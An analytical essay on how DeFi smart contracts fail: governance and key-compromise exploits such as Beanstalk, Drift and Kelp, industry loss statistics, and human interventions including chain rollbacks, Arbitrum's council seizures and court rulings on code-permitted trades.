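Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited assets received votes on changes to the project. Halborn's *Explained* describes an emergency rule that let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets and waited 24 hours. The attacker then took out flash loans of more than $1 billion, deposited the money to get votes, passed the proposal, received the assets and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the project's loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Anyone could have read the proposal during the wait, but the votes that passed it did not exist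 until the attacker deposited the borrowed money.

Giving votes to depositors makes sense if a voter who harms the project also harms herself. Someone who owned two-thirds of the deposits would lose heavily by destroying Beanstalk, but someone who borrowed them for one transaction would lose nothing from its collapse. At the 0.09 percent that Aave charged for flash loans in 2021, borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000, which is very little for control of $182 million.

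Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* concludes that the contract counted the votes as designed, and that the mistake was to measure voting power at the moment of the decision. If the contract had counted the votes people held at a fixed time before the proposal, the loans would have been useless.

The project's leaders also blamed the way they counted votes, writing that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" (quoted in The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*). Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the live code differed from the code it had reviewed, and that the developers disputed Omniscia's account. If the specification had excluded borrowed votes, Beanstalk would belong with Balancer and Cetus. But even a perfect programmer told to carry out any proposal with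 two-thirds of the vote would have written a contract with the same weakness.

Two months earlier, someone had taken over Build Finance, a small investment project, without using a flash loan. On 9 February 2022 they proposed to give themselves the power to create the project's tokens. According to Business Insider, a moderator urged holders to vote against the proposal, and it failed. The next day the person moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"* says they had also disabled the chat features that would have alerted more holders to the vote.

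This time the proposal passed. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) reports that the new controller created 1.1 million tokens, used them to drain two trading pools, sold 130,000 tokens of another kind from the treasury, and then created a billion more.

*Who Controls a DAO?* (2022) discusses whether the Build Finance takeover was theft or a valid election. Holders of only about 5,000 of the 130,000 tokens (4 percent) voted. The winner had enough tokens, the proposal was public and the contract gave him the powers it described. Buying control of a company is also legal, but company law then limits what the buyer can do to the remaining shareholders, while Build Finance's contract had no such limit.

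Counting votes at an earlier time would not have helped much, since he already had his tokens, but a minimum turnout might have. A 20 percent threshold would have required 26,000 votes, about five times as many as people cast. But a project whose members hardly ever vote might then be unable to pass anything, including repairs. The members have to decide which rule they want, and programmers can then implement it.

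### Sound code and captured authority

Drift was one of the largest trading platforms on Solana. A five-person council held its admin powers, and any two members could act together without a waiting period, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature*. On 1 April 2026, an attacker used two members' signatures to take control.

The attacker got the signatures in advance. BlockSec concludes that two members signed harmful transactions without realizing what they were, probably because of phishing or misleading requests. Solana transactions normally expire soon after signing, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps them valid until someone submits them. The attacker had been preparing these transactions since 23 March. Four Pillars reports that Drift moved its admin powers to a new group of signers on 27 March, apparently for unrelated reasons,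 and that the attacker reached the new signers too.

Once in control, the attacker listed a nearly worthless token as collateral, raised its reported price, loosened the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against it. QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) says this took less than 12 minutes and did not result from a contract vulnerability. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported that Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million. The false price resembles an oracle failure, but it came from someone who already had the authority to change the oracle.

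The code was supposed to carry out instructions signed by any two council members, and it did. A programmer could not have made it detect that the two members had misunderstood what they signed. A one-day waiting period would have given the other three members a chance to notice, but it would also have delayed the council in a real emergency.

Seventeen days later, Kelp lost even more. Its token, rsETH, represents deposited ether, and a bridge lets people use it on several blockchains. The bridge kept rsETH in escrow on Ethereum and released it when a message arrived that someone had locked the same amount on another blockchain. Kelp relied on a company called LayerZero both to carry these messages and to run the single verifier that confirmed them. The verifier had the same role as the courier in the delivery escrow.

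According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the attack began on 6 March, when someone deceived a LayerZero developer and stole credentials for the company's cloud systems. The attackers altered two servers that the verifier used to check the state of other blockchains. These servers gave false answers only to the verifier, so LayerZero's monitoring did not detect them, according to OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack*. The attackers also overloaded the servers they could not alter, which left the verifier dependent on the two they had altered.

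On 18 April the verifier wrongly confirmed that someone had locked 116,500 rsETH on the Unichain blockchain. The escrow then released that amount, which was worth about $292 million and made up 74 percent of its holdings, according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026). The attackers pledged most of it on Aave and borrowed $190 million in ether.

OpenZeppelin found no bug in Kelp's contracts and blamed the decision to rely on one verifier. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) agrees that the escrow worked as designed. Both firms sell services meant to catch such problems, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. But LayerZero would have gained from finding a bug in Kelp's code, and its report traces the breach to LayerZero's own systems.

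Kelp and LayerZero still dispute who chose the single-verifier setting. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp the day after the attack. Kelp answered that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. LayerZero later apologized and accepted that it should not have let its verifier be the only one for high-value transactions. According to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, LayerZero says Kelp had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one, while Kelp says LayerZero approved the change.

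OpenZeppelin argues that a second, independent verifier would have stopped the theft. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of deceiving each verifier and the chances are independent, they have a 0.01 percent chance of deceiving both. But if both verifiers consult the same servers, the chance is still 1 percent.

### How far better code would help

The case for better code is stronger than these examples might suggest, because programmers can also write safeguards against bad rules and careless keyholders. Beanstalk could have counted votes as of an earlier time, Drift could have delayed changes by a day, and Kelp could have required two verifiers, as LayerZero's documentation recommended. A perfect programmer who also chose the rules and settings could perhaps have prevented all seven losses.

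But somebody has to think of a safeguard before anyone can check the code for it. Formal verification would have confirmed that Beanstalk's contract carried out any proposal with two-thirds of the votes, and that Drift's carried out any instruction signed by two of its five signers. Both proofs would have been correct on the day of the theft, and more people might have deposited money because of them.

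AI agents that read code well face the same limit. An agent checking these contracts before paying in might have spotted the rounding error in Balancer or the wrong limit in Cetus, and it might have objected to how Beanstalk counted votes. It could also have noticed that Drift required only two signatures and Kelp only one verifier. But it could not have learned from the code that two of Drift's council members had already signed the wrong transactions, or that someone had altered LayerZero's servers.

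Code that matched its specification would have prevented the losses at Balancer, Cetus and Truebit, which made up about $377 million, or a third, of the $1.14 billion lost in the seven exploits. The seven cases are well known and are not a representative sample. With such code in place, attackers might also have put more effort into other targets. Trail of Bits argues that they turned to subtle arithmetic flaws because easier ones had become scarce. If the arithmetic flaws disappeared too, attackers would have more reason to deceive the people who hold keys or run servers, as they did at Drift and LayerZero.

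## How often coded contracts fail and how much is lost

Estimating how often contracts fail requires the much longer lists of incidents that researchers and security firms keep. The headline totals from these lists usually include coins stolen from exchange companies and from people tricked into signing a transfer, and most of those losses were not caused by faulty contracts.

### The record from 2018 to early 2026

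The main academic dataset, from *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), is now dated. It covers 181 DeFi incidents on Ethereum and the similar BNB Smart Chain between 30 April 2018 and 30 April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. The average number of incidents rose from 3.1 a month in 2020 to 8.5 a month in early 2022. Deposits also grew, to a peak of $253 billion in December 2021, so the increase in incidents doesn't show that contracts became less safe.

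Coding mistakes contributed to 42 percent of the incidents. Design flaws in the financial service, such as relying on a price that anyone could move, contributed to 40 percent. Failures outside the contract, including stolen keys and dishonest operators, contributed to 30 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an incident can have several causes. Price manipulation on the ledger accounted for 28 incidents, compromised keys or wallets for 22, and reentrancy, the flaw in The DAO, for only 12.

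Zhou and colleagues break down the losses by type of service. Bridges lost more than $850 million, and so did yield farms, which move deposits around in search of interest. Exchange contracts lost $450 million, although they held more money than bridges and yield farms combined.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) breaks down losses by cause for 218 incidents from January 2022 to late March 2026, which cost $7.76 billion in total. Beyer works at Oak Security, which sells audits. His data include incidents at exchange companies. The table combines some of his smaller categories and leaves out a few unclassified cases.

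| Cause | Incidents | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | $1,894 million | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | $1,511 million | 19.5% |
| Bridge exploits and forged or replayed signatures | 6 | $1,109 million | 14.3% |
| Access control | 30 | $994 million | 12.8% |
| Errors of logic or arithmetic, and reentrancy | 58 | $842 million | 10.8% |
| Manipulated prices | 43 | $666 million | 8.6% |
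| Attacks through suppliers, and hostile votes | 12 | $449 million | 5.8% |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266 million | 3.4% |

Beyer attributes 49.6 percent of losses to stolen keys, deception, attacks through suppliers and hostile votes, all causes outside the contract's code. That share is probably too low because it appears to leave out the $624 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022. Beyer describes that theft as a compromise of five of the bridge's nine validators' keys, but his total for the whole group that year is only $502 million, so he must have counted it elsewhere. Including it would raise the share to about 58 percent. He also includes Beanstalk, where the contract's own voting rule was at fault, and removing it would lower the share by a smaller amount.

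The eight largest thefts account for half of these losses, and the smallest 198 for less than 29 percent. The two datasets are not independent, because both draw on the Rekt News archive and they overlap in early 2022.

### Contracts, keys and exchanges in 2025 and 2026

The security firm Hacken reports contract exploits separately from stolen keys, phishing and other losses. The table uses Hacken's yearly report for 2025, its *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) and its third-quarter figures. The split for the first quarter comes from BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026).

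| Period | All losses | Contract exploits | Share of losses | Contract exploits / all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4,004 million | $512 million | 13% | not given |
| January–March 2026 | $483 million | $86 million | 18% | 28 / 44 |
| April–June 2026 | $764 million | $88 million | 11% | 44 / 67 |
| July–September 2026 | $1,180 million | $228 million | 19% | 71 / 107 |

In each quarter of 2026, contract exploits made up about two-thirds of incidents but less than a fifth of the money lost. A few large cases account for much of the contract losses. Cetus and Balancer together lost $351 million in 2025, and without them contract losses that year would have been $161 million.

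The largest theft of 2025 took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and it shows that failures of contracts cannot always be cleanly separated from failures of keys. Beyer explains that Bybit kept the coins in a contract that required several signatures, and that the attackers tricked the signers into approving a disguised change to it. Like Drift's contract, Bybit's carried out what its signers had approved.

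On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from another exchange company, Binance. This theft is weak evidence about DeFi, as running totals from the data service DefiLlama show. On the day of the breach, before the theft was added, DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026) listed $21.195 billion in thefts of all kinds since its records began, including $9.286 billion from DeFi. By 28 November the overall total had risen 31 percent, to $27.66 billion, but the DeFi total had risen only 0.6 percent, to $9.345 billion.

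Frances (2026) estimates losses through October at $8.74 billion including Binance and $2.38 billion excluding it. The lower figure is about 5 percent below that for the same months of 2025, even though the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325. Better detection of small thefts could also produce such a rise, but Hacken's count of contract exploits grew from 28 to 71 in two quarters, so at least part of the increase is probably real. Hacken found no second-quarter exploit that investigators had traced to AI tools.

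### A rough yearly loss rate

Judging these losses requires knowing how much money was at risk. The usual measure is total value locked, the market value of the tokens that DeFi contracts hold. DefiLlama (2026) put it at $74.05 billion in early July 2026, near the middle of the nine months that Hacken's quarterly figures cover.

```
contract losses, January–September:   86.2 + 87.7 + 228  = $401.9 million
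the same pace for a full year:        401.9 × 12/9       = $535.9 million
divided by value locked:              535.9 / 74,050     = 0.72 percent
```

Contract exploits therefore cost roughly 70 cents a year for every $100 in DeFi. At that rate, the buyer who locks $100 in the delivery escrow for seven days would lose about 1.4 cents on average.

Depositors also lose money when someone steals a contract's keys or deceives its verifier. Hacken puts all losses at DeFi projects at $133 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $751 million in the second, which includes Drift and Kelp. At the pace of those six months, a year's losses would equal 2.4 percent of the value locked. That rate is closer to what the average DeFi depositor faced in that period, but the lower rate is a better guide to a contract that nobody can change and that depends on no outside verifier.

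Both rates use the value locked at a single moment. The rate for contract exploits falls to 0.54 percent if the average over the period was $100 billion, and rises to 1.07 percent if it was $50 billion. Value locked changes with token prices even when nobody deposits or withdraws. It can also count the same asset twice, since a receipt for a deposit, such as Kelp's rsETH, can serve as collateral in a second contract.

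The losses are uncertain too. Hacken's contract total for the second quarter includes $15 million that a trading bot's operator claimed to have lost, although the independently verified figure was about $7.5 million. The total leaves out $6.7 million lost at TrustedVolumes, where a missing check let an attacker register as a signer, because Hacken grouped that case with stolen-key thefts. Another loss as large as the one at Cetus would matter more than either choice, adding 0.3 percentage points to the yearly rate.

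The rate is also an average over dollars, so it isn't the chance that a particular contract will fail. Most depositors lose nothing in a given year, but a few lose everything. Attackers have more reason to study a contract that holds $100 million than one that holds $100, so a small escrow with unusual code may be safer than the average suggests. But if thousands of small escrows share the same code, one flaw could make all of them worth attacking.

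### Contracts that held

Trackers list only failures, so estimating how many projects avoid them requires other data. Zhou and colleagues found that 56 of 776 DeFi projects on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain had suffered an exploit by the end of April 2022. The other 93 percent had no recorded attack. The true share is probably lower, because the incident dataset contained 181 attacks but only 56 of the listed projects matched any of them. Some projects may have been attacked more than once, but many victims were evidently missing from the list, perhaps because they had closed. Some of the listed projects had also had little time to fail.

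In the older sample, attackers had exploited 4.1 percent of the audited projects and 15.5 percent of the others. Careful teams are more likely to pay for an audit, so audits may account for only part of this difference. Audited projects still made up 23 of the 56 victims, because nearly three-quarters of all the projects had audits. This helps explain why audited projects also appear among later victims. Beyer reports that 105 of his 218 incidents hit projects with at least one public audit, and Hacken (2026) counted six audited projects among the victims in the first quarter of 2026, one of which had gone through 18 audits.

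Beyer cites a 2021 study by Perez and Livshits, which found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2 percent of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Most of the money at risk was in a small number of contracts. A contract may therefore have avoided exploitation because its code is sound, even if a tool flagged it, or because it holds too little money to be worth stealing.

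The volume that contracts handle is better evidence that they usually work. DefiLlama reported $43.53 billion of trades on DeFi exchanges in one week of early July 2026, a pace of about $1.7 trillion over nine months. Losses from all the contract exploits Hacken counted in nine months equal about 2.4 cents per $100 traded at that pace. Traders also lose money to frontrunning, which Zhou and colleagues counted only when their sources listed it as an incident.

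The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports that DeFi losses stayed low in 2025 while the value locked recovered, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. In earlier years, more deposits had usually brought more successful attacks, so Chainalysis took the change as a possible sign of better security. DeFi projects then lost more in the second quarter of 2026 than the $647 million Hacken's quarterly figures show for all of 2025, which weakens that conclusion. But Drift and Kelp account for most of the second-quarter losses, so the code may still have improved.

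A list of contracts that have survived for years leaves out those that ran for years before failing. Balancer would have been on such a list in October 2025, and Truebit in December 2025, but both have since failed.

### How far to trust the counts

The trackers report very different loss totals. For 2025, The Block cites the total from Chainalysis, Unlock Blockchain cites the one from the security firm SlowMist, and Frances cites those from CertiK and DefiLlama.

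| Tracker | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacken | $4.00 billion |
| Chainalysis | $3.4 billion |
| CertiK | $3.35 billion |
| SlowMist | $2.94 billion |
| DefiLlama | $2.72 billion |

Some of the gap exists because the firms count different kinds of losses. Hacken's total includes $952 million lost to phishing and $317 million lost to "rug pulls", in which a project's developers steal the deposits. Without these losses, the total would be $2.74 billion, almost the same as DefiLlama's, although the match may be a coincidence.

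The sources also label losses differently. Hacken attributes 53 percent of the 2025 losses it counted to "access control", a category that consists largely of stolen keys and deceived staff. Beyer puts those in separate categories, so his 12.8 percent for access control is not comparable. A few entries have little to do with blockchains. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports that the largest loss CertiK recorded for November 2026, about half of the month's total, was $133 million in unauthorized transfers from a French bank's own account.

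The number of incidents is even less certain than the amounts lost. For the first half of 2026, Hacken's quarterly reports add up to 111 incidents and $1.25 billion in losses. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) counts three times as many incidents, 344, but its total of $1.31 billion is only about 5 percent higher. The extra cases evidently add little money, but they do change the size of a typical loss. Hacken gives a median loss of $670,000 for the third quarter of 2026. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median attacker's profit of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million across 541 real exploits that programmers had reproduced.

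Most of these firms sell audits, monitoring or investigations, so they gain when customers worry about theft. Their figures may still be accurate, and the large thefts are visible on public ledgers, but the firms have a reason to prefer gross totals, which ignore recoveries. CertiK counted $3.03 billion frozen or returned in October 2026, mostly from Binance, leaving a net loss of about $3.47 billion for the month. Hacken's total for contract losses in 2025 includes $42 million from the exchange GMX, although the attacker returned about 90 percent of it.

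For agreements between two parties, the most serious gap in the data is that trackers look for thefts. Victims are unlikely to report a buyer who cheats the delivery escrow by staying silent, a payment that stays locked, or a cracked part sold at full price. Zhou and colleagues counted accidents, but only those that had reached a public database, so nobody knows how often small contracts pay the wrong party.

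## Who can override the code: network reversals, freezes and court rulings

Some of the losses in these counts were later recovered. After several large exploits, validators, token issuers or the holders of an admin key took the money back without the attacker's signature, as most of Ethereum's operators did after the DAO exploit in 2016. In other cases people could have intervened but declined to. Victims and prosecutors have also gone to court, where defendants have often argued that the code allowed what happened.

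### The Cronos rollback

Tectonic was the largest lending platform on Cronos, a blockchain closely associated with the exchange Crypto.com. It held about $122 million, nearly half the capital on the chain, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Cronos Blockchain Halts After Tectonic Exploit Leaves Most Funds Stranded On-Chain* (2026). It accepted its own thinly traded token, TONIC, as collateral. Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* reports that Tectonic listed only two sources for TONIC's price, one of them Crypto.com.

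*Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) describes how an attacker drove the price of TONIC up about a hundredfold within minutes on 30 August 2026. The attacker then used the inflated tokens as collateral to borrow $120.4 million across nine of Tectonic's markets. Avraham Eisenberg had used much the same method on Mango Markets.

According to Cronos's own post-mortem, as reported by The Block, the team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes, and the validators stopped the chain more than an hour later. Crowdfund Insider therefore seems to be wrong in reporting that they stopped it within minutes of detecting the attack. The validators then restored the ledger to the last block before the attack, discarding 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour 54 minutes of history. The chain was running again about 11 hours after the attack began. Cronos Network (2026)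 called this a "validator-consensus emergency action to protect users".

The rollback reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing. Another $9.19 million, or 7.6 percent of the total, had already moved to other blockchains, where the Cronos validators could not reverse it.

It also reversed every unrelated transaction in the same period. If the delivery escrow had been running on Cronos and the courier had confirmed a delivery during those two hours, the contract would have paid the seller 100. The rollback would have returned the 100 to the contract, but the buyer would still have the part. The courier could confirm again, but if the seven days had run out while the chain was stopped, the buyer might claim her refund first. Someone who had paid a stranger cash for tokens in that period would have lost the tokens and could only ask for the cash back.

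Cronos said it had weighed "the finality users expect from a chain against the funds at risk". Finality means a settled transaction stays settled. The team correctly argued that restarting without a rollback would have left the borrowed assets with the attacker. Whether the rollback was worth it also depends on how much legitimate activity it undid and who made the decision.

Cronos has 33 validators, who serve by invitation only. Protos reports that Crypto.com and its affiliated validators held a majority of the voting power. Crypto.com had also promoted Tectonic to its customers for months, so it had its own reasons to want a rescue.

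An earlier decision is more worrying for anyone who relies on this group. In 2021 Cronos destroyed 70 billion of its CRO tokens, supposedly forever, to make the rest scarcer. In March 2025 the same majority voted to create them again, overriding heavy opposition. The rollback was a response to a theft, but no emergency required the new tokens.

### The Parity wallets

Ethereum's community faced a loss of similar size in 2017 and did not reverse it. Parity Technologies, whose co-founder Gavin Wood had also co-founded Ethereum, supplied a wallet contract that required several signatures. To save fees, each wallet loaded most of its code from one shared library, which was itself a contract. Parity had never assigned the library an owner. On 6 November 2017 a user known as devops199 used the function that sets the owner to take ownership, then called *kill*, which destroyed the library. The user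 said it was an accident.

The accident disabled 587 wallets, which held about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Everyone could still see the ether on the ledger, but the code that could pay it out no longer existed.

In April 2018 a Parity employee proposed a change to Ethereum's rules that would put working code back at the library's address. In a vote weighted by ether, about 55 percent of the vote was against the proposal and 39 percent was in favour. Ethereum never adopted it.

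In some ways this rescue was easier to justify than the one in 2016. It would have taken nothing from anybody and reversed no transaction, and nobody disputed who owned the ether. But the wallets held only about half a percent of all ether, compared with about 14 percent for The DAO, so many fewer voters had money at stake. There was also no deadline, because nobody could move the frozen ether. More than half of it belonged to Polkadot, another of Wood's blockchain projects, which made the proposal look like a favour to an insider. Opponents also worried that everyone who had ever locked up ether by mistake would ask for the same help, and they had already seen one fork split the network.

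### Seizures without a key

Some blockchains are designed to give a few people the power to take money back with much less disruption. Arbitrum is a second-layer network, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Contracts on Ethereum govern how Arbitrum works, and a Security Council can change them in an emergency if nine of its 12 keyholders sign.

After the theft from Kelp on 18 April 2026, 30,766 ether of the proceeds ended up at an address on Arbitrum. The ether was worth about $71 million, nearly a quarter of the $292 million stolen, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Only the attackers had the private key, but the council moved the ether anyway. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains how:

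1. The council changed the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a temporary function.
2. The function sent Arbitrum a transaction that appeared to come from the attackers' address, although nobody had signed it with their key.
3. This transaction moved the ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders can unlock.
4. The council put the old contract back.

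A single atomic transaction made all the changes on Ethereum, so nobody else could use the new function before it disappeared. Arbitrum kept running and did not split. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the action to 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, New York time, but The Block had reported it 23 hours before that, so the council must have acted on the evening of the 20th.

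One member of Arbitrum's council said it had acted after "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political", and law enforcement had some input. Travers Smith notes that the council's power to intervene seems to have been part of Arbitrum's design, but that many users may not have known about it. The council can still intervene in an escrow on Arbitrum even if the escrow has no admin key of its own.

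The council used the method again on 30 October, a day after the Binance theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council took 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, from an address linked to the attack. They were worth about $31 million at 2 November prices. In December the token holders' vote on giving the assets to Binance passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The council acted faster the second time and for less than half the money, though two cases are too few to show a trend.

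Freezing money can also start a new dispute over who should get it. Families of terrorism victims hold $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea, and many people blamed North Korean hackers for the Kelp theft, so the families' lawyers obtained a restraining notice that stopped Arbitrum's token holders from giving the ether to Kelp's victims. The lending platform Aave replied that a thief does not own what he steals, and that the claim that North Korea was behind the theft rested largely on internet rumours.

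COINTURK's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH'yi Aave'ye taşıyacak* (in Turkish) reports that Judge Margaret Garnett, in New York, allowed Arbitrum DAO to transfer $71 million in ETH to Aave if the token holders approved. Nobody who took part would breach the notice. But the families kept their claim to the money, and Aave must hand it over if they win.

Token issuers have a more routine power to freeze money. After the Binance theft, Tether froze about $1.6 billion of its dollar token USDT and Circle froze more than $800 million of USDC, according to their chief executives (Geo News, *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen*, 2026). If the buyer of the machine part pays into the escrow in USDC, both parties depend on Circle as well as on the code, because Circle can freeze the 100 even if nobody can change the contract.

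### Returns by negotiation

Attackers sometimes return the money. In August 2021 an attacker took more than $610 million from Poly Network, which moves tokens between blockchains, and returned all of it within 15 days, claiming to have acted to expose a flaw. Poly Network began calling the attacker "Mr. White Hat", after the term for hackers who find flaws to get them fixed, and offered a $500,000 reward and a post as chief security adviser. Charlie Steele, a former US Justice Department official, objected that a private company has no authority to promise immunity from prosecution.

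Liquid, a network attached to Bitcoin and run by a federation, did not get everything back. On 6 September 2026, self-described white hats withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, from the federation's wallet (Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, quotes its first statement). Blockstream, the company that created Liquid, reached them through signed messages embedded in Bitcoin transactions. The white hats said they would return most of the money once Blockstream had fixed the flaw and every computer on the network had installed the fix.

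Union of Arab Banks' *Liquid Recovers 85% of Bitcoin Withdrawn in Exploit* reports a partial recovery. The missing 15 percent is about 600 bitcoin, or $48 million. The condition that repairs come before the money was returned was sensible, since an earlier return would have exposed the money to the next attacker. But Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, questioned whether the group should be called white hats.

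These deals are renegotiations of the kind contract theory predicts, with the attacker holding the assets while the parties bargain. Eisenberg kept about $49 million after similar talks with Mango's council. An attacker who expects the authorities or a token issuer to block most of the money has a reason to settle, so the power to freeze assets may matter even when nobody uses it. Tether had frozen $33 million of the Poly Network assets before the attacker returned the rest, although the attacker claimed to have planned the return all along.

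### When people intervene

| Case | Money involved | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether taken | Most of Ethereum's operators | Returned after 33 days |
| Parity, 2017 | 514,000 ether locked | Most of Ethereum's operators | Refused |
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | About $600 million | The chain's validators | Chain halted, most of the money contained |
| Kelp on Arbitrum, April 2026 | $71 million | 9 of 12 keyholders | Seized within about three days |
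| Cronos, August 2026 | $120.4 million | The chain's 33 invited validators | Rolled back within 11 hours |
| Bitget and THORChain, September 2026 | More than $380 million | THORChain's validators | Refused |

The BNB Chain case began when an exploit of a bridge created extra BNB, the chain's currency. Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, announced in a post that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the chain (reproduced in Fortune, *binance smart chain halts after exploit*, 2022).

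THORChain, which swaps coins between blockchains, refused a similar request in September 2026. After hackers stole more than $380 million from the exchange Bitget, Bitget's chief executive asked THORChain to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain replied that it was "decentralized and permissionless". But Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack* points out that THORChain's validators had halted trading in May, when THORChain itself lost about $10 million.

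THORChain says the halt in May protected the whole system and did not blacklist the hacker. Temporarily stopping everyone is different from choosing which customers to serve, but THORChain also had a financial reason to refuse. It handled $678 million in the two days after the Bitget theft, compared with $20 million to $60 million a day in the week before, and it earned almost $1.2 million.

The share of a network's own wealth at risk explains these decisions better than the amount of money alone. THORChain stopped over $10 million of its own money but not over $380 million of other people's. The DAO and Tectonic each held a large part of their network's wealth, while the Parity wallets held very little of theirs. Arbitrum's council is an exception, because the Kelp money was not Arbitrum's, although some of Arbitrum's users were exposed to the losses.

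A network that needs weeks to agree can recover only stolen money that cannot leave in the meantime. The code held the DAO attacker's ether for about a month, which gave thousands of operators time to organize a fork. On Cronos, 7.6 percent of the stolen money had gone in under two hours.

The number of people who must agree therefore matters a great deal. Nine keyholders or 33 validators can join one call. Daodu explains that Bitcoin and Ethereum are hard to rewind because thousands of independent miners or validators would have to coordinate, not because it is mathematically impossible. Parties to a contract can find out how many people it would take to override it, but not whether those people would choose to do so.

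### Mistakes between programs

Courts have also had to decide whether the result of a program should stand. The leading case on mistakes between trading programs, *B2C2 v Quoine*, concerned Quoine, an exchange company in Singapore whose software did not run on a blockchain. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its platform off from the prices on other exchanges. The platform's software then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral, and it began buying ether for them at any price on offer. The only large offers came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market price.

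Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The platform's terms said a completed order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake, and that the law does not let one party hold another to a mistake it knew about. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled four to one for B2C2 in February 2020. A deterministic program does only what it was programmed to do, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for when his program lacked market data, and he hadn't meant to exploit anyone's error. The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades.

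The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trade, because any reasonable trader who saw the price would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test depends on what an honest person would think on discovering the trade, and it would apply to many of the exploits that people have defended as permitted by the code. The majority's test protects a party whose programmer was honest, even if the result is absurd.

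The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent may choose a price that its developer never thought about, so asking what the developer knew might reveal nothing. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

B2C2 won on the argument that the program's result stands, but it did not get back the bitcoin the program had given it. The trial judge had refused to order its return because the price of bitcoin had risen so much by then, and left B2C2 to claim damages.

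### The criminal cases

Eisenberg defended his trade on Mango Markets by saying the platform allowed it. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions. He set aside the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the prosecution's links to New York were too weak. That ruling leaves open whether the trade was illegal manipulation. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the prosecution had not proved that Eisenberg told Mango anything false. Mango's software let users borrow against whatever value it calculated for their collateral. The platform had published no rule against manipulating that value and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. The prosecution appealed.

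The judge therefore accepted a narrow form of the defence, that a person who uses an automatic system with no other rules might not have lied to anyone. He did not find that code permits whatever it fails to prevent. A platform can change this by publishing rules. Travers Smith observes that the terms of use for Drift and Aave now specify a governing law and a court or arbitrator. Such terms give a victim something to enforce, but they also mean that the code is not the whole agreement.

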